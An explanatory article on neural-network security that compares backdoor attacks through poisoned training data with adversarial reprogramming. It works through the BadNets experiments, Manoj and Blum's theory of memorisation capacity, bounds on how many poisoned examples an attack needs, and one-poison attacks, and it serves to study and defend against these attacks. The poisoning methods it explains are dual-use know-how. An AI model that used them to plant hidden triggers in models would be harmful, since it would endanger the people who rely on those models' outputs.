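# Backdoor Attacks and Adversarial Reprogramming Compared

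## What each attack changes: the weights or the inputs

Backdoor attacks and adversarial reprogramming both make a neural network do something its owner did not intend. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the network's training, usually by adding altered examples to the training data. The trained network behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an output the attacker chose in advance. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker leaves the trained network unchanged and makes it perform a different task by transforming its inputs and relabelling its outputs.

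Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on them. Less than a year later, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, got networks built to name the objects in photographs to count squares instead. Researchers still use the definitions from both papers, although those image classifiers are now outdated.

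### Classifiers, weights and gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns a score for each possible label. The predicted label is the one with the highest score. A neural network computes $f$ in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a table of numbers, adds further numbers, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. The table entries and added numbers from all the layers are usually called the weights, written $\theta$, and $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on $x$ with those weights. A feature is any property of the input, such as an edge or a texture, that the network can detect and use for its prediction.

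Training chooses $\theta$. It needs a set of examples $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$, and a loss function $L$ that measures how far a prediction lies from the correct label. The aim is to find the weights with the smallest total loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of realistic size, so training uses the gradient to lower the loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step lowers the weights whose entries are positive and raises those whose entries are negative, all by small amounts. Training then computes a new gradient and repeats the step many thousands of times. Afterwards, the developer tests the network on labelled examples kept out of training.

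The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, computed with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per pixel, which measures how the loss changes as that pixel changes. Someone who knows the weights can follow this gradient to change an image step by step until the network gives the output they want. Adversarial reprogramming in its original form depends on this input gradient. An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need to compute any gradients, because the victim's own training run computes the ones that update the weights.

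### The two attacks as formulas

Take the backdoor first. Let $\tau(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and let $y_t$ be the attacker's label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The attacker adds a set $P$ of poisoned examples to the clean training set $D$. In the standard version each poisoned example carries the trigger and the false label $y_t$. Training on the mixture gives new weights:

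$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big) + \sum_{x\in P} L\big(f(\tau(x);\theta),\, y_t\big) \Big]$$

If the attack works, $f(x;\theta')$ is the correct label for nearly all ordinary inputs, and $f(\tau(x);\theta')$ is $y_t$ for nearly all triggered ones. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, illustrate this with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam messages, adds a special character to each, labels them "not spam" and gets them into the training set. The trained filter then tends to pass any spam with that character and handles all other mail as before. Manoj and Blum also state explicitly that the trigger must not change the true label, a condition that informal accounts leave out. Spam with an odd character is still spam, and a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. Without that condition, the network's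 changed answer might be correct.

The definition has barely changed since. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses the same elements: a trigger-insertion function, a target label and a poisoned training set. It distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which give the poisoned examples false labels, from clean-label attacks, which keep the true ones. A person who checks images against labels finds no error in a clean-label attack.

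For reprogramming, the original task is whatever the owner trained the network to do, and the new task is some other function $g$ that the attacker wants to compute on inputs $\tilde{x}$ of a different kind. The weights stay at $\theta$. The attacker looks for two functions to wrap around the network, one for each end:

$$h_{\text{out}}\big(f(h_{\text{in}}(\tilde{x});\,\theta)\big) \approx g(\tilde{x})$$

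The input transformation $h_{\text{in}}$ converts a new-task input into one the network accepts and adds a learned pattern, called the program, which is the same for every input. The output mapping $h_{\text{out}}$ translates the network's original labels into labels for the new task. In the square-counting example, $h_{\text{in}}$ puts a small picture of squares in the middle of a large frame of coloured noise, and the frame is the program. The output mapping is a fixed, arbitrary list that pairs ten of the network's object labels with the numbers one to ten; "ostrich", for example, stands for ten squares. The attacker searches for a frame that makes the network output the label paired with the correct count.

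So reprogramming also involves training, but the attacker trains the program and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The program in that example has at most 299 × 299 × 3 (about 268,000) values, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

The formulas also show that "weights against inputs" is a slight simplification, because both attackers alter inputs. A backdoor does nothing until an input contains the trigger, which is why the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacks differ in why the added pattern works. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger, since training will teach the network to respond to it; the same trigger would typically do little to a network without the backdoor. A reprogramming attacker has to find a pattern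 to which the existing weights already respond in the way the attacker needs.

### Who attacks, when, and at whose cost

| | Backdoor attack | Adversarial reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training, and again when presenting a triggered input | Only once the network is finished |
| Access needed | Part of the training data, the training process or the weights; later, a way to get the trigger into an input | The weights and gradients, or in some versions only the ability to send inputs and see outputs |
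| What persists afterwards | Altered weights, in every copy of the model | Nothing in the model; the attacker keeps the program and the output mapping |
| Who is harmed | Mainly people who rely on the model's predictions | Mainly the owner, whose computing the attacker takes or whose rules the attacker breaks |
| What success means | Triggered inputs get the attacker's label and ordinary inputs still get the right one | High accuracy on the new task |

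Poisoning data is only one way to plant a backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, adds malicious code in the training software and direct edits to the weights. In Gu and colleagues' version of the original scenario, a user sends a network design to a dishonest outside trainer, receives weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. The trainer does not need to see the test set, because it contains no triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers both this case and one that requires less of the attacker, who poisons a dataset, posts it on a public repository such as Hugging Face, and waits for someone to train on it.

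An attacker can reprogram a model with either white-box or black-box access. Elsayed and colleagues assumed white-box access, in which the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like any customer of an online service. *Mondrian* (2023), a paper about cutting the cost of queries to commercial language models, points out that a black-box attacker can set up their own service on top of someone else's and use the host model to do the classifying.

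That explains the row on harm. A backdoored sign detector endangers the passengers of a car that fails to stop, who may never have heard of the company that trained the detector. Reprogramming can do harm without giving anyone a wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues imagined an attacker who uses a photo-storage service's image classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and then opens spam accounts. They considered theft of computing the most direct harm. Another major danger, they thought, was that an attacker could make a provider's system do work that the provider's ethical rules forbid.

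It is unclear whether either attacker has broken into anything. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) say that backdoor attacks violate the traditional notion of authorised access and that reprogramming does not. But their backdoor entry assumes a malicious provider, and they say that data poisoning in general does not violate authorised access. Someone who posts poisoned images in public seems to be in the same position as the reprogrammer, since both use only channels open to everyone. The taxonomy also lists reprogramming as an attack on integrity, which it defines as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify a system, although reprogramming does not modify the system.

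*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the usual two measures of a backdoor's success: attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label, and clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Both are needed because a model that gives every input the attacker's label has a perfect attack success rate, but its owner would notice the low clean accuracy and reject it. Studies also report the poison fraction, the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned, because an attack that needs a tenth of the data is less of a threat than one that needs a thousandth.

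### Adversarial examples, fine-tuning and hijacking

Adversarial examples, the best-known attack on neural networks, differ from both backdoors and reprogramming. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an unmodified network gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta;\theta)$ is a wrong label for $x$. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas their backdoor attack introduces a flaw on purpose. Reprogramming is more similar to adversarial examples, since it also works on unmodified weights and in its basic form uses the same gradients. But an ordinary adversarial example changes one prediction, and a targeted attacker has to choose the wrong answer beforehand. An adversarial program changes the rule from inputs to answers, so an attacker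 who reprograms a network to count squares can give it new pictures without counting the squares first. The program also doesn't have to be small, because there may be no onlooker to deceive.

Universal perturbations, which lie between the two, are single patterns that cause errors on most images an attacker adds them to. Englert and Lazić (2022) note in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that an adversarial program is also one pattern for all inputs, but its purpose is high accuracy on another task rather than a high error rate.

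Fine-tuning, like reprogramming, makes a trained network perform a new task, but it does so by continuing to train the network on examples of that task, which changes its weights. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as modifying the model to fit the task, whereas reprogramming modifies the task to fit the model. In reprogramming, the number of values to learn depends mostly on the size of the task's inputs and outputs and hardly at all on the size of the network. This makes reprogramming attractive for benign uses too, and people have used it to classify medical images and to predict whether molecules are toxic. In benign uses, the program is often called a visual prompt. The paper also includes written prompts to language models in the same family of methods, because a prompt also redirects a fixed network through its input. Most members of this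 broad family are not attacks.

Model hijacking changes both the weights and the inputs. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, poisoned a network's training set so that it also learned a second task. They disguised the second task's images to look like the first's, trained the network on both, and translated the output labels back afterwards. A network for classifying small photographs of animals and vehicles learned to read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on its original task. In the notation above this is $h_{\text{out}}(f(h_{\text{in}}(\tilde{x});\theta'))$, the reprogramming formula with a backdoor's weights. Salem and colleagues regard the backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task is to give every triggered input the same label.

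Hijacking shows that an attack's persistence and its victim, which the table combines, are separate matters. Whether the attack persists after the attacker leaves depends on whether the weights changed, while who gets hurt depends on what the attacker wants from the outputs. A hijacked model keeps its altered weights, as a backdoored model does, but the victim Salem and colleagues worry about is the model's owner, who may have to answer for an illegal service that the model now provides.

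### Two senses of memorisation

People often describe a backdoor as noise, a meaningless trigger pattern that an oversized network has memorised. "Memorised" has two senses here, and the claim is much more plausible in one than in the other.

In the first sense, a network stores single training examples and gets each one right only because that example was in the training set. Researchers have shown that networks can do this. They trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule, so the networks could succeed only by storing the examples.

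In the second sense, a model memorises a rule about a pattern that is irrelevant to the real task, such as "if there is a yellow sticker, answer speed limit". Manoj and Blum use the word this way. Their "memorisation capacity" is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while staying correct on real data. They distinguish it from storing training examples by describing it as excess capacity "on top of the learning problem at hand".

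Testing the network on a photograph taken after training, of a new stop sign with the sticker on it, shows whether the network has learned the rule or only stored its poisoned examples. If it has learned the rule, the sticker is enough to produce the attacker's label. If it has only stored the examples, there is no reason to expect that label, because the new photograph matches none of them.

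## How poisoned training data installs a trigger

Training lowers the loss on the whole training set and does not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose an attacker adds 300 photographs of stop signs to a dataset that already contains thousands, and each added photograph shows a yellow sticker and is falsely labeled "speed limit". Early in training, the network learns to treat the octagonal shape, red paint and letters as evidence for "stop", because this lowers the loss on the thousands of clean photographs. The poisoned photographs share these features, so the network answers "stop" for them too, and their loss is high.

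Training can lower that loss in two ways. It can weaken the evidence from the shape, paint and letters, but this raises the loss on every clean stop sign. It can also make the sticker count heavily in favour of "speed limit", which doesn't raise the loss on the clean photographs because none of them has a sticker. The gradient adds up the effects of all the examples, so thousands of clean stop signs counteract any weakening of the real evidence, but the sticker's weight can grow until it outweighs everything else in the picture. A network could instead fit each poisoned photograph by some peculiarity, such as a tree in the background, but the sticker's weight grows faster because the sticker appears in 300 photographs and each tree in only one.

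The response to a sticker depends on many weights in a deep network, but on only one in a small enough linear classifier.

### A backdoor in two dimensions

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With two input values the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the answer is + if the score is positive and − if it is negative. Take this training set:

- $(1, 0)$ with the label +
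- $(-1, 0)$ with the label −
- $(1, 2)$ with the label −, the poisoned example

The first value is the real evidence for the label, and the second is zero in all clean data. The attacker took the clean point $(1,0)$, added the trigger $(0,2)$ and gave the result a false label.

The weights $(1,-1)$ fit all three examples, with scores of 1, −1 and 1 − 2 = −1. On the poisoned example, the real evidence still contributes +1, but the trigger contributes −2.

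Training can reach such weights in one step. A common loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\cdot\text{score}})$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 1, each example changes the weights by $\tfrac{1}{2}y$ times its coordinates. The two clean points contribute $(\tfrac12, 0)$ each and the poisoned one contributes $(-\tfrac12,-1)$. The total is $(\tfrac12,-1)$, which already classifies all three examples as labelled. The clean examples raised the first weight and the poisoned one lowered it, but only the poisoned example affected the second weight.

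No test on clean data can reveal the backdoor. Every clean input has the form $(x_1, 0)$, so its score is $w_1x_1$ regardless of the second weight. The weights $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-50)$ therefore have the same clean accuracy.

The backdoor also works on inputs outside the training set. The trigger lowers the score of the new point $(0.5, 0)$ from 0.5 to −1.5. But it only lowers the score of $(3,0)$ from 3 to 1, so the attack fails there. The real evidence outweighs the trigger, which the attacker could overcome by adding $(0,4)$ instead.

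Experiments show the same dependence on the trigger's strength. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) tests a linear model on synthetic data, with triggers of strength 1, 3 and 5. At a poison fraction of 1%, the attack success rates were 8%, 14% and 33%. At 5%, they were 12%, 43% and 74%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% or 93%. A second model, which could learn its own features, reached higher success rates at strengths 3 and 5. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) tests real photographs, using a square patch in the corner as the trigger. The attack success rate was 87% when the patch's pixel value was 15, on a scale from 0 to 255, and 99% when it was 30.

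### The BadNets experiments

The first experiment by Gu and colleagues in 2017 closely resembles the two-dimensional example. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. They checked that the bottom-right corner was dark in every clean image, so its pixels correspond to the second coordinate above, and put their trigger there, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them.

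An attacker who could design the network freely could simply add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker has to accept the user's design, so they tested whether training alone could make one ordinary network do both jobs. They picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a false label to the training set, and retrained the network. In some cases the training error fell only after they also changed the step size and the number of images per step, which a dishonest trainer can do but someone who only posts poisoned data cannot.

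The honest network misclassified 0.50% of test digits. Gu and colleagues made 90 backdoored versions, one for every pair of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. They also tried a harder attack, in which the trigger should make the network classify each digit as the next one up. The trigger cannot do this by always favouring one label, because the network still has to recognise the digit. More than 99% of triggered images got the intended wrong label, and the average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the honest network's.

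The street-sign experiment used a larger network, trained on 8,612 images from the United States. The network finds signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop, speed limit and warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
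| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy as comparable to the honest network's, which is fair for the square and the flower but somewhat overstated for the bomb. The averages also hide a drop of between 3.6 and 12 points in accuracy on speed limit signs, the class with the attacker's label, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The attack did work outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

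Inside the digit networks, some of the small pattern detectors in the first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger. The street-sign networks had no such detectors in the first layer, perhaps because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But three groups of units in the last convolutional layer, the last stage that extracts visual features, were active only when a sticker was present.

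These units survived partial retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When they multiplied the weights leading into the trigger units by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

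In 2017, Gu and colleagues found it notable that the digit attack worked with a poison fraction of only 10%. The same kind of attack has since succeeded with far less. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports 99.97% success and 91.27% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The poison fraction was 0.5%, or 250 of the 50,000 training images.

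*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, covers attacks that poison 0.1% to 10% of the training images. Without a defence, attacks mostly succeeded more often as this fraction rose. At 1%, success also depended on which images the attacker chose to poison, but at 10% most ways of choosing them worked about equally well.

### Manoj and Blum's conditions for a backdoor

These experiments show that backdoors can work, but not what makes them possible. Manoj and Blum answered that question for a simplified setting. Every input has one of two labels, +1 or −1, and a true classifier $h^*$ gives the right one. Clean inputs come from a probability distribution $D$. The learner has a fixed class of classifiers $H$ that contains $h^*$, such as all linear classifiers. It picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training set, a rule known as empirical risk minimisation.

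A trigger in this setting is a patch function, which takes an input and returns an altered one. The patch must not change the true label, so $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$ must hold with probability 1 for clean inputs. For linear classifiers, the simplest patch adds a fixed vector $\eta$ to every input. The true label stays the same if $\eta$ is perpendicular to the true weight vector, because the true score doesn't change. The label also stays the same if $\eta$ is shorter than the margin $\gamma$, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest clean point.

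The attacker knows $D$ and $h^*$ and chooses a label $t$, a patch and a number $m$. They draw $m$ random inputs whose true label is not $t$, patch them, label them $t$ and add them to the training set. The attack counts as successful if some classifier in $H$ makes no errors on the combined set and if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner ends up with a classifier $\hat h$ such that

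$$\Pr_{x \sim D \,\mid\, h^*(x)\neq t}\big[\hat h(\text{patch}(x)) = t\big] \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$$

So the attack success rate on new inputs must be at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$, however many clean examples the learner has. Given enough clean examples, the classifier will also be accurate on clean data.

Whether this is possible depends on the memorisation capacity. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a family of sets of inputs. The memorisation capacity of $H$ on top of $h^*$ is the largest number $k$ for which $\mathcal{C}$ contains non-overlapping, non-empty sets $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k \in \{+1,-1\}$, some $\hat h$ in $H$ satisfies both

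$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

The second condition makes the sets irrelevant to the real task. If clean inputs fell into $X_i$ with positive probability, at least one of the two labels for $X_i$ would cause errors on clean data. In the two-dimensional example, $X_1$ can be the positive points with the trigger added. The weights $(1,0)$ label them +, and the weights $(1,-1)$ label them − as long as the first value is below 2. Both weight vectors classify all clean data correctly, so the capacity is at least 1.

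For backdoors, the relevant family $\mathcal{C}$ contains one set for each available patch. Each set consists of all the inputs that the patch can produce from the class the attacker wants to disguise. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack that meets the goal exists if the capacity for this family is at least 1 (Theorem 9), but not if it is zero (Theorem 10). They show that with a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once, each with its own label. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj's 2025 doctoral thesis, presents the same framework.

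A short proof shows that capacity is necessary for an attack to succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds. The learner's classifier then gives nearly all patched inputs the wrong label $t$. If patched inputs had positive probability under the clean distribution $D$, the classifier would make errors on clean data that no amount of clean training data could remove, and the attack would have failed. The patched inputs therefore have probability zero under $D$. The class $H$ contains the true classifier, which labels them correctly, and another classifier that labels them $t$ while remaining correct on clean data, so $H$ can memorise the set of patched inputs.

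### Where spare capacity comes from

In the simplest case, memorisation capacity comes from input directions in which clean data have no component. Suppose each input has $d$ values but all clean inputs lie in a subspace with only $s$ dimensions. A linear classifier then has a memorisation capacity of at least $d - s$, because there are $d - s$ directions at right angles to all the clean data and to each other. A weight along any of these directions has no effect on a clean score, but the attacker needs it to be large enough for a trigger in that direction to outweigh the strongest real evidence. Since the directions are independent, each can have its own trigger and label. In the two-dimensional example, $d$ is 2 and $s$ is 1. If 100 of the 784 pixels in a set of greyscale images were dark in every clean image, a linear classifier could carry at least 100 separate backdoors.

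The unused direction can be a feature computed from the input, not just a raw input value. Manoj and Blum's Theorem 3 covers any classifier that takes a weighted sum of fixed features. A backdoor can be installed if some feature is zero on all clean inputs and the trigger makes it nonzero without changing the features the clean data use. For example, every pixel may vary across clean images while some combination of pixel values never occurs.

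An attacker might not know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum's Theorem 5 shows that they can often pick one at random. The part of a random vector of length 1 that lies inside a given $s$-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of $s/d$. With 20,000 input values and clean data in a 20-dimensional subspace, that is 0.001, so nearly all of the vector lies in unused directions. The remainder could in principle change an input's true label, but not if it is shorter than the margin. This leads to the condition

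$$d \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{s \,\log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times" and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. A narrow margin requires many more spare dimensions.

Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity of a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin can drop to zero when the clean data fill a convex body, meaning a solid region without dents or holes. Suppose the clean points in the two-dimensional example instead fall evenly over a disc around the origin, with the sign of the first value still giving the true label. The weights $(1,-1)$ tilt the boundary by 45 degrees, so the classifier gets a quarter of clean inputs wrong, namely those in two wedges between the old and new boundaries. A smaller tilt gives thinner wedges, but any tilt causes some errors, so the only classifier without errors is the true one,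 which ignores the trigger.

More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when clean data cover the whole input space. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and classifiers that can switch between + and − a limited number of times over that range. Memorising a false label at a single point takes up to two switches, one to leave the true label and one to return to it. If the learner's classifiers can switch ten times and the truth needs only four switches, six are spare and the capacity is at least 3. A single point has probability zero, so the false label there never shows up on clean data. To use it, an attacker would need a patch that moves inputs exactly onto that point.

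### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Manoj and Blum's Theorem 9 also says how many poisoned examples are enough:

$$m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\text{VC}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\right)$$

Here VC($H$) is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is and is an upper limit on the memorisation capacity. The formula does not include the size of the clean training set, so an attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned examples against 10,000 clean ones needs no more than 1,000 against 10 million, even though the poison fraction drops from about 9% to 0.01%.

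The reason is that the learner fits every training example, whether clean or poisoned. If one particular classifier gives the attacker's label to only 99% of triggered inputs, the chance that it fits 500 random poisoned examples correctly is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. So if a classifier fits all 500, the trigger probably works on it nearly always. The VC dimension matters because the learner searches through many classifiers, and one of them might fit by luck. Adding clean examples doesn't affect this argument, because the learner must still fit the poisoned ones.

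The formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so a linear classifier on them has a VC dimension of 3,073. Without its unknown constant, the formula gives about 308,000 poisoned examples for a 99% success rate with a 1% chance of failure. That is about six times the size of the whole training set. The experiment with ResNet-18 needed only about 250 images, even though ResNet-18 is much more flexible than a linear classifier.

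One poisoned example can be enough to install a backdoor in a linear classifier. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for an attacker who knows how the victim trains, how many clean examples there are and how large they can be, but has not seen any of them. Their poisoned example is a vector of length $r$ in a random direction, not added to any clean input. The victim minimises a loss that penalises both errors and large weights, with a constant $C$ setting how much errors matter. If the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, only the poisoned example affects the weight along it. That weight can grow to $Cr$, which gives the poisoned example a score of up to $Cr^2$. The loss penalises scores below 1, so any length above $1/\sqrt{C}$ suffices. They also proved that in this case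 the poisoned classifier gives exactly the same answers on clean data as one trained without the poisoned example.

If clean data do use the direction, they may push against the poisoned example. Let $R$ be the greatest length of a clean input and $\tau$ the largest share of any clean input's length that lies along the chosen direction. In the worst case all $n$ clean examples push the same way, and the attacker needs

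$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

An attacker can use a single poisoned example, but the strength needed to guarantee success then grows with the size of the clean training set. In practice, much less strength was enough. Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, with linear models and small neural networks, and the classifiers gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. On a version of CIFAR-10 that only required telling vehicles from animals, the poisoned example had no greater vector length than an ordinary image. But the trigger added at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so a system that rejects impossible pixel values would probably stop it. The researchers did not study whether anyone would detect the attack.

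### How far the theory reaches

Manoj and Blum's results are exact, but they depend on assumptions that rarely hold in real training. Their theorems cover only two labels, while a digit reader has ten, though the argument about unused directions doesn't seem to need two. The assumption of a perfect classifier matters more, because real datasets contain mislabelled and ambiguous images, and a simple class of classifiers may have no member that fits them all.

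When no classifier fits every example, the learner has to trade some errors against others, so the poison fraction matters again. Suppose the disc of clean data from the earlier example has a radius of 1 and contains 10,000 examples. The weights $(1,-0.01)$ tilt the boundary by about half a degree and misclassify roughly 32 of them. With these weights, a trigger of $(0,200)$ lowers every score by 2, which is more than any clean input can contribute. A learner that minimises total errors will choose these weights over the true ones once the attacker adds more than about 32 examples poisoned with this trigger. With 100,000 clean examples, the attacker would need more than about 320. The memorisation capacity here is zero, so Theorem 10 rules out a perfect attack, but it does not protect against an attacker who accepts a clean error of 0.3% and can use a trigger far outside the normal range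 of inputs.

Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They assumed a fixed poison fraction and a trigger that is the same vector for every input. They asked how long the trigger must be for the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs to shrink as fast, as training data increase, as the clean-input errors of a model trained only on clean data. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. If the clean data in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution that spreads in every direction, the best trigger points in the direction in which they vary least. The attack then succeeds if the trigger's squared length exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of training examples, and it fails below a smaller constant times the same logarithm. Data that vary only a little in some direction are therefore nearly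 as vulnerable as data that do not vary in that direction at all.

Whether poisoned data can install a backdoor also depends on the learner's rule. In Manoj and Blum's Theorem 6, the learner is given the margin $\gamma$ that should separate the classes and accepts only a classifier that reaches it. Every training example must score at least 1 in favour of its label, and the weight vector can be no longer than $1/\gamma$. A trigger has to change the score by 2 to turn −1 into +1, but a trigger no longer than $\gamma$ can change it by at most $\gamma \times 1/\gamma = 1$. With enough poisoned examples in the training set, no classifier meets the requirement, so the learner rejects the data. The two-dimensional backdoor would also fail this test, although its trigger is longer, because the margin there is 1, which limits the weights to a length of 1, and the backdoored weights $(1,-1)$ have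 a length of about 1.41. A learner can therefore avoid a backdoor even when its class of classifiers has room for one, as Manoj and Blum's further results on detecting and filtering poisoned data confirm.

For deep networks, the theory gives an explanation but no usable numbers. Nobody can determine the memorisation capacity of ResNet-18 on photographs, and the VC dimension of a network with millions of weights makes the formula for $m$ even more pessimistic than it is for linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum note that VC-dimension arguments do not explain why neural networks do well on new data. Peinemann and colleagues' proof covers only networks with very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

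Model size is a common but incomplete explanation for backdoors. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, write that the attacker exploits over-parameterisation, the excess learning ability of the target model. Manoj and Blum's examples support this only in part, because a linear classifier with a fixed number of weights can have a capacity of zero or of thousands, depending on which directions the clean data use. Some backdoors also need no spare capacity. Ngo and colleagues' attack leaves the classifier's weights alone and adds a separate circuit, which checks each image for a hidden digital signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. This circuit is much like the second network that Gu and colleagues' attacker was not allowed to build. The attack uses no poisoned data, so a memorisation capacity of zero would not prevent it.

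## Is the trigger memorised noise or a learned feature?

A trigger is noise in the sense that it is unrelated to the correct label, so clean data don't train a network to respond to it. Manoj and Blum proved that a perfect backdoor needs some memorisation capacity, which supports the claim that backdoors depend on memorisation.

But networks could use that capacity to learn a rule that covers a whole set of inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether they do this or memorise the poisoned examples one by one.

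### Stored examples and learned rules

In the best-known experiment with random labels, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images in 2017. The networks fitted the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

Feldman's 2020 work on memorisation defines how far a network depends on storing a particular example. Train many networks with the example $(x_i, y_i)$ in the training set $S$ and many without it, and compare how often they give $x_i$ the label $y_i$:

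$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[f_{S}(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr\big[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

For a randomly labelled CIFAR-10 image, the first probability is close to 1 and the second is about 0.1, because there are ten labels, so the score is about 0.9. In the earlier ResNet-18 experiment, 250 poisoned images were enough for a nearly perfect backdoor. A network trained on 249 of them would almost certainly give the attacker's label to the one left out, so that image's score would be close to zero. The score is low even though the network learns the backdoor from the poisoned images as a group, because it hardly depends on any one of them.

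Some backdoors do store examples. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes models trained to reproduce particular training images when an input contains the matching trigger pattern. The copies got worse as the number of stored images grew, and models with more parameters could store more of them. On CIFAR images, storing more also lowered accuracy on the main task. An ordinary trigger rule doesn't use more of the model's capacity for each additional image, since one rule covers every image with the trigger.

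Poisoned examples are also easy to learn, which we would not expect if the trigger were noise. Zhang and colleagues' networks took somewhat longer to fit random labels than true ones. With backdoors, *BackdoorBench* found that in most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and faster still with more poison or a stronger trigger. It attributes this to the uniformity of poisoned examples. A network can classify them all by finding one patch, whereas clean images of birds, for example, vary in shape and colour. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean examples end training with losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so low loss is not a reliable test for poisoning.

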